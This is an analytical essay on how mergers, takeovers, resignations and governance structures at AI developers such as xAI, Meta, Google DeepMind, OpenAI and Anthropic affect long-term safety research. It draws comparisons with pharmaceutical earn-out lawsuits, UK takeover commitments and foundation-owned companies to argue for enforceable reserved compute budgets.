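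The Washington Post's reporting fits the accounts of Field's sources better. After Musk returned to xAI full-time in spring 2025, he promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. The company also loosened its restrictions on sexual material. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about this kind of reward, which can do harm even without a takeover. Still, Kim observed the company's leaders directly, and a chief executive can ask for safety testing while rewarding people for something else.

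xAI's safety team was small in 2025, possibly because an earlier upheaval, the company's merger with X in March of that year, had shrunk a larger team. There is no public figure for the team's size in 2024. Broken promises by a new owner are an unlikely explanation, because Musk already controlled both companies before the merger.

xAI probably lost little long-horizon safety research, because there is no sign that it had much. The team's job was to prevent harms such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. When xAI began hiring again after a scandal over sexualized images in January 2026, one of the new safety jobs was to build software that detects abuse, spam and threats to children. That is useful work, but it is monitoring. Nor did the company lack computing power for anything more ambitious, since its Colossus data center had more than 200,000 Nvidia chips.

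The combined company later cut product staff too. According to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, SpaceX's AI group laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok's image and video tool.

### Meta and the difference between long-term and safety research

Meta reorganized its AI work repeatedly in 2025. In the summer it created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, and in August it split the division into four groups. In October it cut about 600 jobs there. Nusca (2025) reports in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* that the cuts fell on the long-term research laboratory FAIR and on the product and infrastructure teams. They spared TBD Lab, which develops Meta's large language models and continued to hire.

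FAIR lost staff while Meta's spending on AI was at a record level. The company had promised to invest $72 billion in AI that year. Basic physics at Bell Labs, by contrast, shrank when Lucent's sales collapsed. FAIR's losses were mostly due to changed priorities rather than a lack of money.

It also resembles Pan and colleagues' finding that new chief executives tend to close units their predecessors set up. FAIR was more than a decade old, while TBD Lab had started under Wang. But product and infrastructure teams lost jobs too, so Wang wasn't only cutting slow research. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also been unhappy with the company's AI results before Wang arrived. Nusca doesn't break down the 600 jobs by group, and the share of FAIR that was cut would also depend on its size. If FAIR lost 200 people, for example, that would be a fifth of a laboratory of 1,000 but half of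 a laboratory of 400.

Wang told staff that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and that each person would be more "load-bearing". This may well be right for a team racing to finish a model, but a smaller team makes resignations more damaging to a long research program because fewer people could take over the work.

Meta's cuts support the idea that reorganizations endanger long-term research in general, but it is unknown whether Meta did less safety research afterwards. FAIR did basic AI research on topics such as how machines learn, see and use language, and most of this work isn't meant to make AI systems safer. A few projects probably had some bearing on safety, but nobody outside Meta can say how many without a list of the canceled projects.

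### Google DeepMind's safety team after the merger

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind, the AI laboratory it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, its in-house AI research team. In a memo published by Google DeepMind (2023), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff that the combined unit needed greater speed and simpler decisions. He promised to build AI "safely and responsibly" but did not mention the safety team, so a researcher reading the memo at the time might reasonably have worried.

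The team works on severe risks from AGI. By its own account, it grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024, making it about 1.9 times as large in well under two years. In August 2024 it had between 30 and 50 members, depending on who is counted, which implies between 16 and 26 at the start of 2023.

These figures depend on how the team defined its own membership, though it expected other definitions to give similar growth. The 2023 figure includes the months before the merger. Some of the growth was in Frontier Safety, which tests models for dangerous abilities, so the number of researchers working on long-term questions may have grown by less. If the rest of Google DeepMind grew just as fast, the team's share of the company did not rise. Even so, all of 2024 came after the merger, and if the merger had been cutting safety research, the team should not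 have grown by a third within months.

The research is still going three years later. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Rohin Shah, who leads the team, and his colleague Seb Farquhar describe two years of work on interpretability, the oversight of systems more capable than their overseers, and the theory of what makes something an agent (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). The summary gives no headcount. In a companion post, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, they say the team has strong support from Google's leaders and substantial compute (Farquhar and Shah, 2026). People trying to recruit have good reason to say this, but a team that had lost its budget would not be hiring for research in several areas at once.

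Several things probably kept the damage from the merger small. Google already owned both laboratories, and Hassabis ran DeepMind before and after. The safety team had existed since 2016, and Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, was its executive sponsor in 2024. The people who had made promises to the researchers were therefore still there to keep them, as Shleifer and Summers's theory would require. At OpenAI, by contrast, Sutskever lost his influence within days of the board crisis. The DeepMind merger is good evidence that a large reorganization can leave safety research intact, but it is little guide to what would happen after a hostile takeover or the loss of a founder.

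The team's work has changed a good deal. Shah and Farquhar write that they used to favor conceptual approaches that might work for far more capable systems, and avoided the current priorities of Gemini, Google's main family of models. They now "focus more on landing things in production", which means building their methods into the systems Google runs. One example is the probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Shah and Farquhar expect a growing share of the team's effort to go into such work.

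The team gives two reasons for this change. It thinks today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research that progress on aligning them will carry over, and it wants to be ready in case the next few Gemini models start doing much of that research themselves. If so, the horizon of the work has shortened because the danger seems closer, even though the change looks like the slow drift toward practical work that followed the breakup of the Bell System. Shah also told the podcast host Wiblin in December 2025 that putting safety work into practice among the competing constraints of an AI company was a larger difficulty than deciding what work to do.

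Both explanations could be partly right. Researchers who sit close to a product tend to find reasons to work on it. But the team hasn't abandoned the questions that take longest to answer. Its work on oversight includes debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a weaker judge can spot the flaw in a bad argument. At the start of 2025 the team hoped to show within the year that some form of debate beats strong alternatives on a realistic task. By July 2026 most of the oversight group was running debate experiments but had not yet published the results, so a count of its papers would have wrongly suggested that the program was fading.

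The team's interpretability work shows how an ordinary scientific decision can look like a cut to safety research. In 2024 the researchers concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features that people can try to name. They then tried the tool on practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of their effort elsewhere. The people who knew the work best made this decision themselves, under the same leaders, and kept their jobs, whereas Jensen thought it often takes a takeover to end a disappointing project.

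### Anthropic's founding and the resignations of 2026

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 after disagreements over the company's direction, and in 2021 he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic. The founders included Chris Olah, who had led OpenAI's interpretability research, and Ben Mann, whom *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) identifies as a former OpenAI engineer.

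The departures from OpenAI that led to Anthropic were attrition without a change of control, since nobody had ousted OpenAI's leaders or bought the company. They turned out unusually well for the research. Olah and others kept studying the inside of neural networks at Anthropic, and many working relationships survived because a group had moved together. The founders had to leave OpenAI's models behind, but they could raise enough money to train their own, which a single departing researcher could not have done. OpenAI later built another large program, Superalignment. By 2023 both companies had substantial safety research, whereas before the split only OpenAI did.

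The split did not cause all of that growth. Money was pouring into AI in those years and would have paid for more safety research anyway. Nobody knows what the founders would have achieved had they stayed at OpenAI, or how much OpenAI's work slowed while it replaced them. The split also added a strong competitor to the race to build more capable models, and competition is one of the pressures that pull chips and staff away from long projects.

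The people who left xAI in 2026 had money too, and some started companies, but the ones Field describes were working on AI infrastructure and tools for science. People who leave a developer take a research program with them only if there was one and they want to continue it.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which were promises to stop developing its models in certain circumstances even if its competitors carried on. The decision didn't by itself end any research, but it could still affect long-term safety programs. If a company must stop development until it can meet a safety standard, slow safety research delays its products, so even a purely commercial manager has a reason to fund that research. That reason is weaker without the commitment.

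Safety researchers resigned from Anthropic in the same month. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that, within about a week, researchers responsible for safeguards at both Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly quit and warned about the risks of AI. Anthropic's founders were still in charge, and there had been no takeover or boardroom fight to explain the resignations. The timing suggests a shared pressure on both companies. Competition is the obvious candidate, and investor pressure of the kind Stein described is another.

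It is hard to say how much research Anthropic lost. A few resignations a year are normal at any large research organization, and judging whether these were unusual would require knowing how many safety researchers Anthropic employs. Anthropic's rapid growth may also have let its long-term research expand despite the resignations, and there is no earlier figure for safety compute to compare against.

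### Staff, papers and compute across the companies

The few numbers that exist measure different things.

| Company | Safety staff | Compute for safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | About 25 on Superalignment in May 2024 | 1 to 2 percent of the company's total for that team, by former insiders' estimates |
| Anthropic | No total found | About 6 percent of research and development compute in one week of July 2026 |
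| Google DeepMind | 30 to 50 on AGI safety in August 2024 | No share found, but the team said in early 2025 that no project was short of compute |
| xAI | Two or three for most of 2025 | No figure found |
| Meta | No total found | No figure found |

DeepMind's count excludes people who work on the safety of current models, which is mostly what xAI's two or three people did. Counted the same way, xAI might have had no long-term safety researchers. DeepMind's figure has also become harder to interpret since 2024, because work on its Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, has spread from the team to many others at the company.

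Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of its research and development compute, while OpenAI's figure is a share of all its compute. If research and development took half of Anthropic's compute, for example, safety's share of the total would be 3 percent, which is much closer to OpenAI's figure and still includes short-term testing. DeepMind's team judged that a given percentage increase in staff would help about ten times as much as the same percentage increase in compute, so an undisclosed loss of chips is less likely to have hurt it, at least up to early 2025.

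The DeepMind team made its own rough count of papers on AGI safety from 2023 and 2024. It found that Anthropic and DeepMind produced similar numbers, even though Anthropic probably had a considerably larger team, and that OpenAI produced fewer. Neither this count nor Delaney and Guest's survey includes xAI or Meta, where the visible cuts were deepest.

Paper counts will also become a less reliable measure of safety work as safety teams move toward production. DeepMind's researchers publish little of their work on building safeguards into Gemini, so they could publish fewer papers while working just as hard. They also advised more than 70 outside research projects in two years, and a count by employer would credit some of those to universities.

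Data on retention is the weakest part of the record. xAI's founders are the only group here for which both the original number and the number who left are public, and most of them were not safety researchers. Resignation dates can also mislead. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, months after the board crisis, but he told Fortune (2024) that his concerns about the company's culture had begun before the crisis and that the removal of three safety-minded directors had "sort of sealed the deal". A before-and-after count would attribute his departure entirely to the crisis.

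### The cases side by side

The fourth column of the table rates the evidence that safety research changed, whatever the cause. The last column gives the most plausible explanation other than the event itself.

| Event | Date | Change in safety research | Strength of evidence | Rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI researchers leave and found Anthropic | 2020–2021 | Interpretability work continues at a new company, and OpenAI later builds another program | Good for the move, weak for the net effect | Investment in AI was rising everywhere |
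| Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain | April 2023 | AGI safety team nearly doubles by August 2024, then turns toward production | Moderate, since the figures are the team's own | The whole company may have grown as fast, and faster AI progress may explain the later turn |
| OpenAI's board fires and reinstates Altman | November 2023 | Superalignment loses influence and closes six months later | Good for the closure, moderate for the loss of compute | The compute shortage and the turn toward products began earlier |
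| Meta reorganizes its AI division | Summer to October 2025 | FAIR loses staff, but the effect on safety research is unknown | Good for FAIR, none for safety research | Zuckerberg was already unhappy with Meta's results in AI |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitments and safety researchers resign, with no change of control | February 2026 | Some researchers leave, with no measured change in long-term work | Weak | Competition affected several developers at once |
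| SpaceX acquires xAI | February 2026 | No safety team appears on the new organization chart | Moderate, from the chart and anonymous former employees | The team was already tiny, and three senior safety leaders had announced their exits in December 2025 |

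## Contracts and reserved budgets as protection

Google DeepMind's safety team probably did well after the 2023 merger because the people who had made promises to it were still in charge. A contract should make research depend less on who is in charge, because it still binds the company after its leaders leave or someone buys it. Most of the court cases that test whether such contracts hold come from medicine, where people who sell a small company often insist on written terms about the research they are handing over.

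The usual arrangement is an earn-out, a part of the purchase price that the buyer pays only if the acquired project reaches agreed milestones. It protects the buyer from overpaying for a project that fails. But the sellers risk the buyer neglecting the project, and the buyer may have a reason to, since it must pay for each milestone reached. Sellers therefore ask for an efforts clause, which obliges the buyer to put a stated level of effort into the project.

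Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a specialized business court, the Court of Chancery. On consecutive days in September 2024, two of its judges ruled that buyers had broken efforts clauses.

### Auris Health's surgical robot

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health in 2019 for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion if Auris's products reached ten milestones. Eight of these were regulatory approvals, most of them for a surgical robot called iPlatform. Auris had not been looking for a buyer, and its leaders were wary because J&J was developing its own robot, Verb. They negotiated an unusually strict clause that required J&J to pursue the approvals with the effort it normally gave a "priority medical device" and barred it from letting the cost of the milestone payments influence its decisions.

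In *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, the trial judge (Will, 2024) found that J&J broke this promise almost at once. Before signing, a J&J executive had capped the budget for all its robots at $500 million to $600 million a year, which made the company less likely to develop both. Four days after the deal closed, a manager drafted plans for a contest between the two. Auris's engineers largely stopped working toward the approvals and patched up their months-old prototype to compete with a robot that had been in development for years.

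Both robots completed all seven test operations, and J&J decided iPlatform was the better choice. It then moved Verb's hardware and more than 200 of Verb's employees into the iPlatform program. The same executive told J&J's chief executive that combining the robots looked better financially once he considered the effect on the earn-out. Within a year, every engineer on Auris's original clinical engineering team for iPlatform had left. J&J had shelved the robot by the end of 2021.

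J&J also spent heavily on the combined program, and by late 2020 the executive had requested $200 million for it. A clause that only required J&J to spend a certain amount under the project's name might not have protected the robot.

Will awarded Auris's former shareholders more than $1 billion, including interest. To value milestones that J&J never reached, Will multiplied each payment by the chance of reaching it, using estimates that both sides had made before the deal. For example, both had put the chance of earning one $100 million payment at 85 percent. After a discount for the wait, that made the payment worth $58 million by Auris's model and $64 million by J&J's, and Will awarded the average, about $61 million. (This payment concerned another Auris robot. J&J owed it for fraud, because it had concealed a patient's death that put the milestone in doubt.)

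The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the ruling in January 2026. It held in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026) that the word "priority" prevented J&J from neglecting the milestones whenever profits or competition favored something else. A safety team would need similar wording, because a developer can nearly always find a more profitable use for its chips.

The court reversed the award for the first iPlatform milestone, which Weinstein, Richter and Epstein put at $300 million in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The contract tied that payment to a type of approval for devices similar to ones already on sale, but regulators later decided that iPlatform needed a different type. Will had found an implied duty to seek that other type, but LeGrow disagreed because the companies could have foreseen the change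 and written a term to cover it. A promise of time on a particular model or type of chip could fail in the same way once the developer replaced it.

The final judgment was for about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the former shareholders.

J&J had also given vaguer assurances, for example that Auris would be semi-autonomous and keep its own culture. Will ruled that these were not fraud and called some of them "fluffy platitudes". Safety researchers who rely on a chief executive's general support for their work may have no stronger legal claim.

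### Alexion's abandoned drug

The drug company Alexion bought Syntimmune in 2018 for an antibody meant to treat rare autoimmune diseases. It paid $400 million and promised up to $800 million more if eight milestones were met. For seven years, it had to work toward those milestones as hard as a similar company would. The contract also gave Alexion "sole discretion" over running the business, but the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) notes that this requirement limited that discretion.

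The program had bad luck from the start. Much of the drug supply turned out to be contaminated, and the pandemic halted the trials. In April 2020 Alexion moved a large part of the program's money to products it had told investors it would launch by 2023. But Alexion kept planning new trials until AstraZeneca bought it in July 2021.

AstraZeneca had promised its shareholders $500 million a year in savings from the deal, and Alexion began reviewing all its programs. Within three weeks, Alexion paused a trial that was due to dose its first patient the following week. It ended the program in December, mainly citing new trial data, although an outside expert and an AstraZeneca specialist had both found no safety problem in the data. Zurn (2024), in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, ruled that Alexion broke the efforts clause by ending the program. Zurn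 also found that the drug had already reached its first milestone, and awarded the $130 million Alexion owed for it.

In a second opinion in the case, Zurn (2025) awarded another $180.9 million for the seven remaining milestones. The award was 27 percent of the $670 million due if all seven were met, because it was discounted for the chance of failure and the years of waiting. Zurn also repeated a 2024 finding that AstraZeneca's pursuit of savings had at least influenced the decision to end the program. This is unusually direct evidence that a change of control led a company to stop a long research project.

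A third ruling, Zurn (2026), shows how slowly the case moved. In August 2026 the parties were still working out the terms of the final judgment, so there was nothing to appeal yet. Alexion still had not made the first milestone payment, which had been due in October 2022. It had won about $12 million from the sellers over the contaminated supply, and most of that money was already in escrow, held by a third party until the dispute ended.

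### Compensation without the research

Alexion's promise to the sellers remained binding after AstraZeneca bought Alexion, so Alexion still owed them money for the program it then ended. The research did not survive in either case. Will wrote, "What remains irretrievably lost is the transformative potential of Auris's robots." The courts awarded money to former shareholders but did not order anyone to restart the work.

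Courts can sometimes order a party to carry out a contract, a remedy called specific performance. Auris's former shareholders had sought it in their lawsuit, but LeGrow refused to send the case back for the trial court to consider it because they had raised the point only in a footnote. An order in 2026 could have done little for the robot anyway, since its original engineers had left years earlier. A safety program planned to last four years, like OpenAI's Superalignment effort, could be over before a court ruled.

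The risk of paying damages may still discourage other buyers from neglecting research. These two cases can't show how often that happens, because buyers who keep their promises are seldom sued. Sellers also sometimes lose. The Delaware Supreme Court (2025) upheld rulings for the drug companies Cephalon and Teva, whose contract also gave the buyer broad discretion but required commercially reasonable efforts. Similar wording can therefore lead to different results, depending on what the buyer did and why.

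How well a contract protects a team also depends on whose efforts it sets as the standard. Alexion had to match the efforts of similar companies, while J&J had to match its own efforts on priority products. Requiring an AI developer to match other developers' support for safety research would be weak protection if they were all moving chips to products at the same time. A right to the same quality of hardware and the same early access as the team training the next model would be stronger.

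### Promises to the British government

Buyers also make promises to governments that want to keep research in the country. During its 2014 bid for AstraZeneca, Pfizer offered the British government commitments, lasting at least five years, to finish AstraZeneca's new research center in Cambridge and keep at least 20 percent of the combined company's research staff in Britain. But Pfizer reserved the right to adjust them if circumstances changed significantly. AstraZeneca rejected the bid, so the commitments were never tested.

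Pfizer's staffing offer would have protected Britain's share of the research staff but not the number of staff there. For example, if the combined company had cut its research staff from 20,000 to 12,000 (hypothetical numbers), the minimum for Britain would have fallen from 4,000 to 2,400, and Pfizer could have dismissed 1,600 people there without breaking its commitment.

Since 2015, Britain's Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for public companies, has required bidders to distinguish their intentions from their binding promises. A binding promise must be specific and have a time limit. The Panel can require an independent supervisor to monitor compliance and can go to court to enforce the promise.

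The Japanese technology group SoftBank made binding promises of this kind when it bought the British chip designer Arm in 2016. It agreed to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and to at least double its British workforce within five years. SoftBank met the jobs target by the deadline in September 2021. In March 2022 Arm announced it would cut up to 15 percent of its staff worldwide, with many of the losses in Britain.

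The timing suggests that the promise postponed some cuts, but there is another explanation. The chip maker Nvidia had abandoned its plan to buy Arm the month before, which left Arm under pressure to reduce costs before selling shares to the public. SoftBank might also have hired most of these people without any promise, since it wanted Arm to grow. And a jobs target doesn't protect any particular research, so Arm could have met it while ending its longest projects.

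### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The South China Morning Post reported this as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, while The Decoder described it as 20 percent of the computing power secured at the time. These amounts differed greatly because AI developers' compute was growing fast.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used them in the first year, and then used 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the next three years, for a total of 4,000. On the narrowest reading, it owed 20 units in total, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If "compute" instead means machines that keep running, it owed a fifth of the machines it had in 2023, which would provide 20 units every year. On the most generous reading, it owed a fifth of whatever it used each year.

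| Year | Compute used | 20 units in total | 20 units each year | 20% of each year's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 20 (6.7%) | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.2%) | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 540 |
| All four | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) | 800 (20%) |

The most generous reading requires 40 times as much compute as the narrowest. The words "secured to date" are evidence against the generous reading, though many readers probably remembered only the 20 percent. Former insiders say the team received 1 to 2 percent of company compute. Over all four years, even that share would have come to 40 to 80 units, more than the narrowest reading requires.

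OpenAI also pledged the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", not to the Superalignment team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore have counted work the team did not control toward the pledge. The word "secured" is unclear too, since it might include chips OpenAI had ordered but not received.

### What an enforceable promise needs

OpenAI's promise lacked several things that the other promises had.

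| Promise | What sets the amount | Schedule | Who checks | Who can enforce it | Result of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J&J to Auris | J&J's usual effort on priority devices | Regulatory milestones due from 2020 to 2023 | A court, after a lawsuit | Former shareholders' representative | Damages for the shareholders |
| Alexion to Syntimmune | Efforts of a similar company | Seven years | A court, after a lawsuit | Former shareholders' representative | Damages for the shareholders |
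| SoftBank on Arm | Twice the British workforce of 2016 | Five years | Takeover Panel | Takeover Panel | Possible court order |
| OpenAI on alignment | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years, with no yearly amounts | Nobody named | Nobody named | None stated |

A developer that promises a share of its compute to safety research needs to define the total from which that share comes. A fixed amount becomes a smaller share as the company grows, and a percentage provides less if the company shrinks, so a contract could promise whichever is larger. For example, a developer could reserve 5 percent of the compute it uses each quarter, with a minimum of 10 units. The contract would also have to specify the quality of the hardware, or the company could meet its target with its oldest chips.

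The schedule should require the company to provide compute every quarter. If it sets only a four-year total, as OpenAI's promise did, nobody can show that the company has missed its commitment until near the end. The quarterly amounts need some flexibility, because a team may need little compute while it designs an experiment and a lot when it runs one. The company could borrow unused compute and return it later.

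Someone outside the company's management has to measure how much of a reserved budget goes to safety research, because a manager under pressure could label product work as safety research. An auditor would need access to the computer logs and a written definition of what counts as safety research.

The party entitled to enforce the promise should not depend on the company for a job. Researchers at OpenAI who complained about compute risked their careers and their shares. The shareholders of Auris and Syntimmune had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake and a representative who could sue for them. A safety team has no such group to enforce promises made to it unless it joined the company through an acquisition. The developer could instead sign the contract with an outside research institute or a funder, which would have the right to see the auditor's reports and to sue.

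The remedy has to restore the research, so a contract could require the company to make up any shortfall in the next quarter before it starts another large training run. The company could also put prepaid computing time in escrow, as Syntimmune's sellers did with money to cover Alexion's claims, so that the team could draw on it without asking a manager. Escrow works best for experiments on published models. Research on unreleased models would still need the developer's cooperation, because few companies would let an outside party hold copies of them.

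Even if a developer bought a safety company, an earn-out, which ties part of the purchase price to milestones, would be a poor substitute for a reserved budget. Milestones have to be easy to verify, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies that researchers would neglect the questions that are hardest to measure. A promise of compute and staff time supports the work whether or not it succeeds.

### The cost of a fixed budget

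A budget that managers can't cut also protects research that deserves to end. Alexion's drug shows how hard it can be to identify such research. By 2021 it would have been the fifth drug of its type for one disease and the third for another, although Alexion had also found two diseases that no competitor was pursuing. The size of Zurn's award implies that the later milestones were more likely to be missed than met. Someone who cared only about patients might reasonably have spent the money on a different drug.

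A contract is less likely to tie researchers to a failing method if it reserves compute for a field of research and lets them choose the projects. A budget tied to sparse autoencoders, for example, would have discouraged Google DeepMind's researchers from moving on when that method disappointed them. Regular outside reviews could also end weak projects without returning their compute to product teams. But defining the field broadly to give researchers this flexibility weakens the protection, because the company can more easily count product work as safety research.

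Companies will also promise less if they expect a court to enforce the promise. OpenAI might have offered far less than 20 percent if it had needed to sign a contract that included an auditor and penalties, but that would not necessarily have been worse for the research. In the example above, an enforceable promise of 2 percent of each year's compute would have provided 80 units over four years, four times as much as the narrowest reading of OpenAI's actual promise.

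## Owners, trusts and boards as protection

Contracts mostly provide compensation after a buyer has ended a research program, but an owner who wants the work to continue could prevent the cut. Some companies have therefore given control to a foundation, a trust or their founders so that investors can't force a change. Whether this protects research or only the people in charge depends on which decisions those people control and what they want.

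### Companies owned by foundations

Industrial foundations, which are common in Northern Europe, own controlling stakes in businesses, usually because the founder donated the shares. They have no shareholders, and their boards typically choose their own successors, so a raider can't buy them. In Stein's model, managers at a company with such an owner should worry less about the current share price and reject fewer long-term projects.

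Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared Danish companies owned by foundations with other companies. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less, survived longer and scored higher on an index of long-term behavior.

Stable ownership is partly built into foundation-owned companies, because a foundation that exists to own a company seldom sells it. Their lower turnover of managers is more informative, since new chief executives tend to cut their predecessors' projects. In a hypothetical example, if the yearly chance of replacing a chief executive were 15 percent at ordinary companies and 10 percent at foundation-owned ones, a four-year program would have a 52 percent chance of finishing under the executive who approved it at an ordinary company and a 66 percent chance at a foundation-owned one.

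Low turnover could also mean that nobody is watching the managers. Most studies have found that foundation-owned companies perform about as well as other companies, or slightly better, although economists long expected weak oversight to make them wasteful. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), which reviews evidence from several European countries and the United States, concludes that the model works financially but depends on good governance that "cannot be taken for granted".

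Low debt may protect research as much as a patient owner does. Bell Labs lost half its researchers when Lucent's sales collapsed. A company with few loans to repay can keep a laboratory open longer in a bad year, and a company can choose to borrow little even if no foundation owns it.

These studies have a selection effect. A founder who leaves a company to a foundation was probably already running it patiently, and the company had to succeed for long enough to be worth leaving. A fairer comparison would use companies whose founders planned a foundation but never set one up, much as Bernstein used companies that planned to list and then withdrew. Industrial foundations also funded some of this research. The Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg foundations, for example, were among those that supported *The Governance of Industrial Foundations Executive and Director Turnover* (2023). The results could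 still be right, but this funding is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

The evidence on research programs is indirect. The index of long-term behavior combines measures of finance and investment, so a company could score well even if it closed a laboratory.

### Novo Nordisk in 2025

A foundation that controls a company can be impatient. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls most of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. In 2025, as growth slowed and the share price fell, Novo replaced its chief executive with Mike Doustdar and announced about 9,000 job cuts.

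The foundation then wanted to replace much of the board, whereas the existing directors had proposed adding some new skills while keeping continuity, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*. The chairman, Helge Lund, and six other directors left. The head of the foundation's holding company and four directors elected by employees stayed, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up*. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation and had run Novo from 2000 to 2016, became chairman of the company.

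The foundation was pressing for faster change, and BioSpace reported that the new board would support Doustdar's restructuring. A long-term owner therefore caused some of the upheaval for the company's staff and directors rather than shielding them from it.

Novo ended its cell therapy research, which included work toward a cure for type 1 diabetes, in October 2025. Doustdar had already taken over, but shareholders didn't elect the new board until November, so the board's replacement can't have caused the decision. The foundation's wish for faster change may have influenced it. Cell therapy was among the company's slower and riskier projects, so ending it fits the idea that new leaders cut long projects first.

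The foundation may still have been acting as a good long-term owner. Novo was losing momentum in the market that paid for its research, and Jensen would say that such a company should drop projects it can't finish. But foundation control didn't guarantee that any particular program would survive. By the end of 2025 the same man chaired both the company and its main owner, and Bloomberg's *Novo Chairman’s Power Grab Leaves No Doubt About Who’s in Charge* (2025) describes him as holding sway over both. If he misjudges which research to keep, few people can overrule him.

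### DeepMind's attempt to separate from Google

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but DeepMind declined to name its members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for an independent legal structure, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google called off the talks in 2021, and the 2023 merger with Google Brain ended the effort.

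DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google already owned it and had funded its research through years of heavy losses. A separate structure would have weakened Google's claim on the results just as they were becoming valuable. DeepMind's scientists could threaten to leave, as Genentech's could, but they would have lost access to Google's chips.

It is unclear whether independence would have helped DeepMind's safety research. The AGI safety team grew quickly under Google's control, and an independent DeepMind would have needed another source of money. OpenAI, which was independent, turned to investors whose expectations grew with its costs. However, the growth of DeepMind's safety team depended on leaders who wanted it, and nothing in DeepMind's legal position would oblige their successors to support it.

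### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the shares but can appoint and remove every director, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, secured this and other conditions before agreeing not to oppose the change.

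The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most specific power. It can require OpenAI to change its safety procedures and can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee intervenes, an internal group advises on the risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release the model.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had campaigned against the restructuring, counts 20 concessions to the two states. In its view, the most important is a rule that directors making decisions about safety and security may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the group called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, which carries some weight because the group had opposed the restructuring.

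The foundation's independence is more doubtful. The two boards initially had almost the same members, so the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who don't sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The chair, Zico Kolter, already met this condition. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and became a non-voting observer on the company's, which appears to meet the requirement. But another critic, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The old nonprofit board's firing of Altman in 2023 is some evidence that it tried,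 though it had to take him back within days.

Some of the conditions concern resources. Delaware secured operational support for the foundation and access to the company's models, tools and employees. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* also lists access to research and intellectual property. The foundation could perhaps use this access to study OpenAI's models. But these commitments do not specify a share of compute or a number of staff for the company's own safety research.

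The committee might influence budgets indirectly by refusing to approve a release until the company had paid for more safety work. That would work better for quick tests than for interpretability research, which would require the committee to delay a product for results that nobody could guarantee.

After these conditions took effect, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, merged its safety teams into research and dismissed three safety researchers. The committee may have approved of these changes, or it may not have been consulted. If closing a safety team counts as a decision about safety, directors would have to ignore the money it saves, but only if the decision reaches them. Executives can usually move researchers or chips without a board vote.

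### Anthropic's trust and founder share

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides control between two bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October for its stock listing, describes a special share that lets the trust elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters.

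According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elected four of the seven directors after the November listing, although one of those seats needs additional approval, and the founders had enough votes to choose the other three. Investors who bought ordinary shares can be outvoted on nearly everything. Amazon and Google, which together own more than a quarter of the company, hold shares with no general vote.

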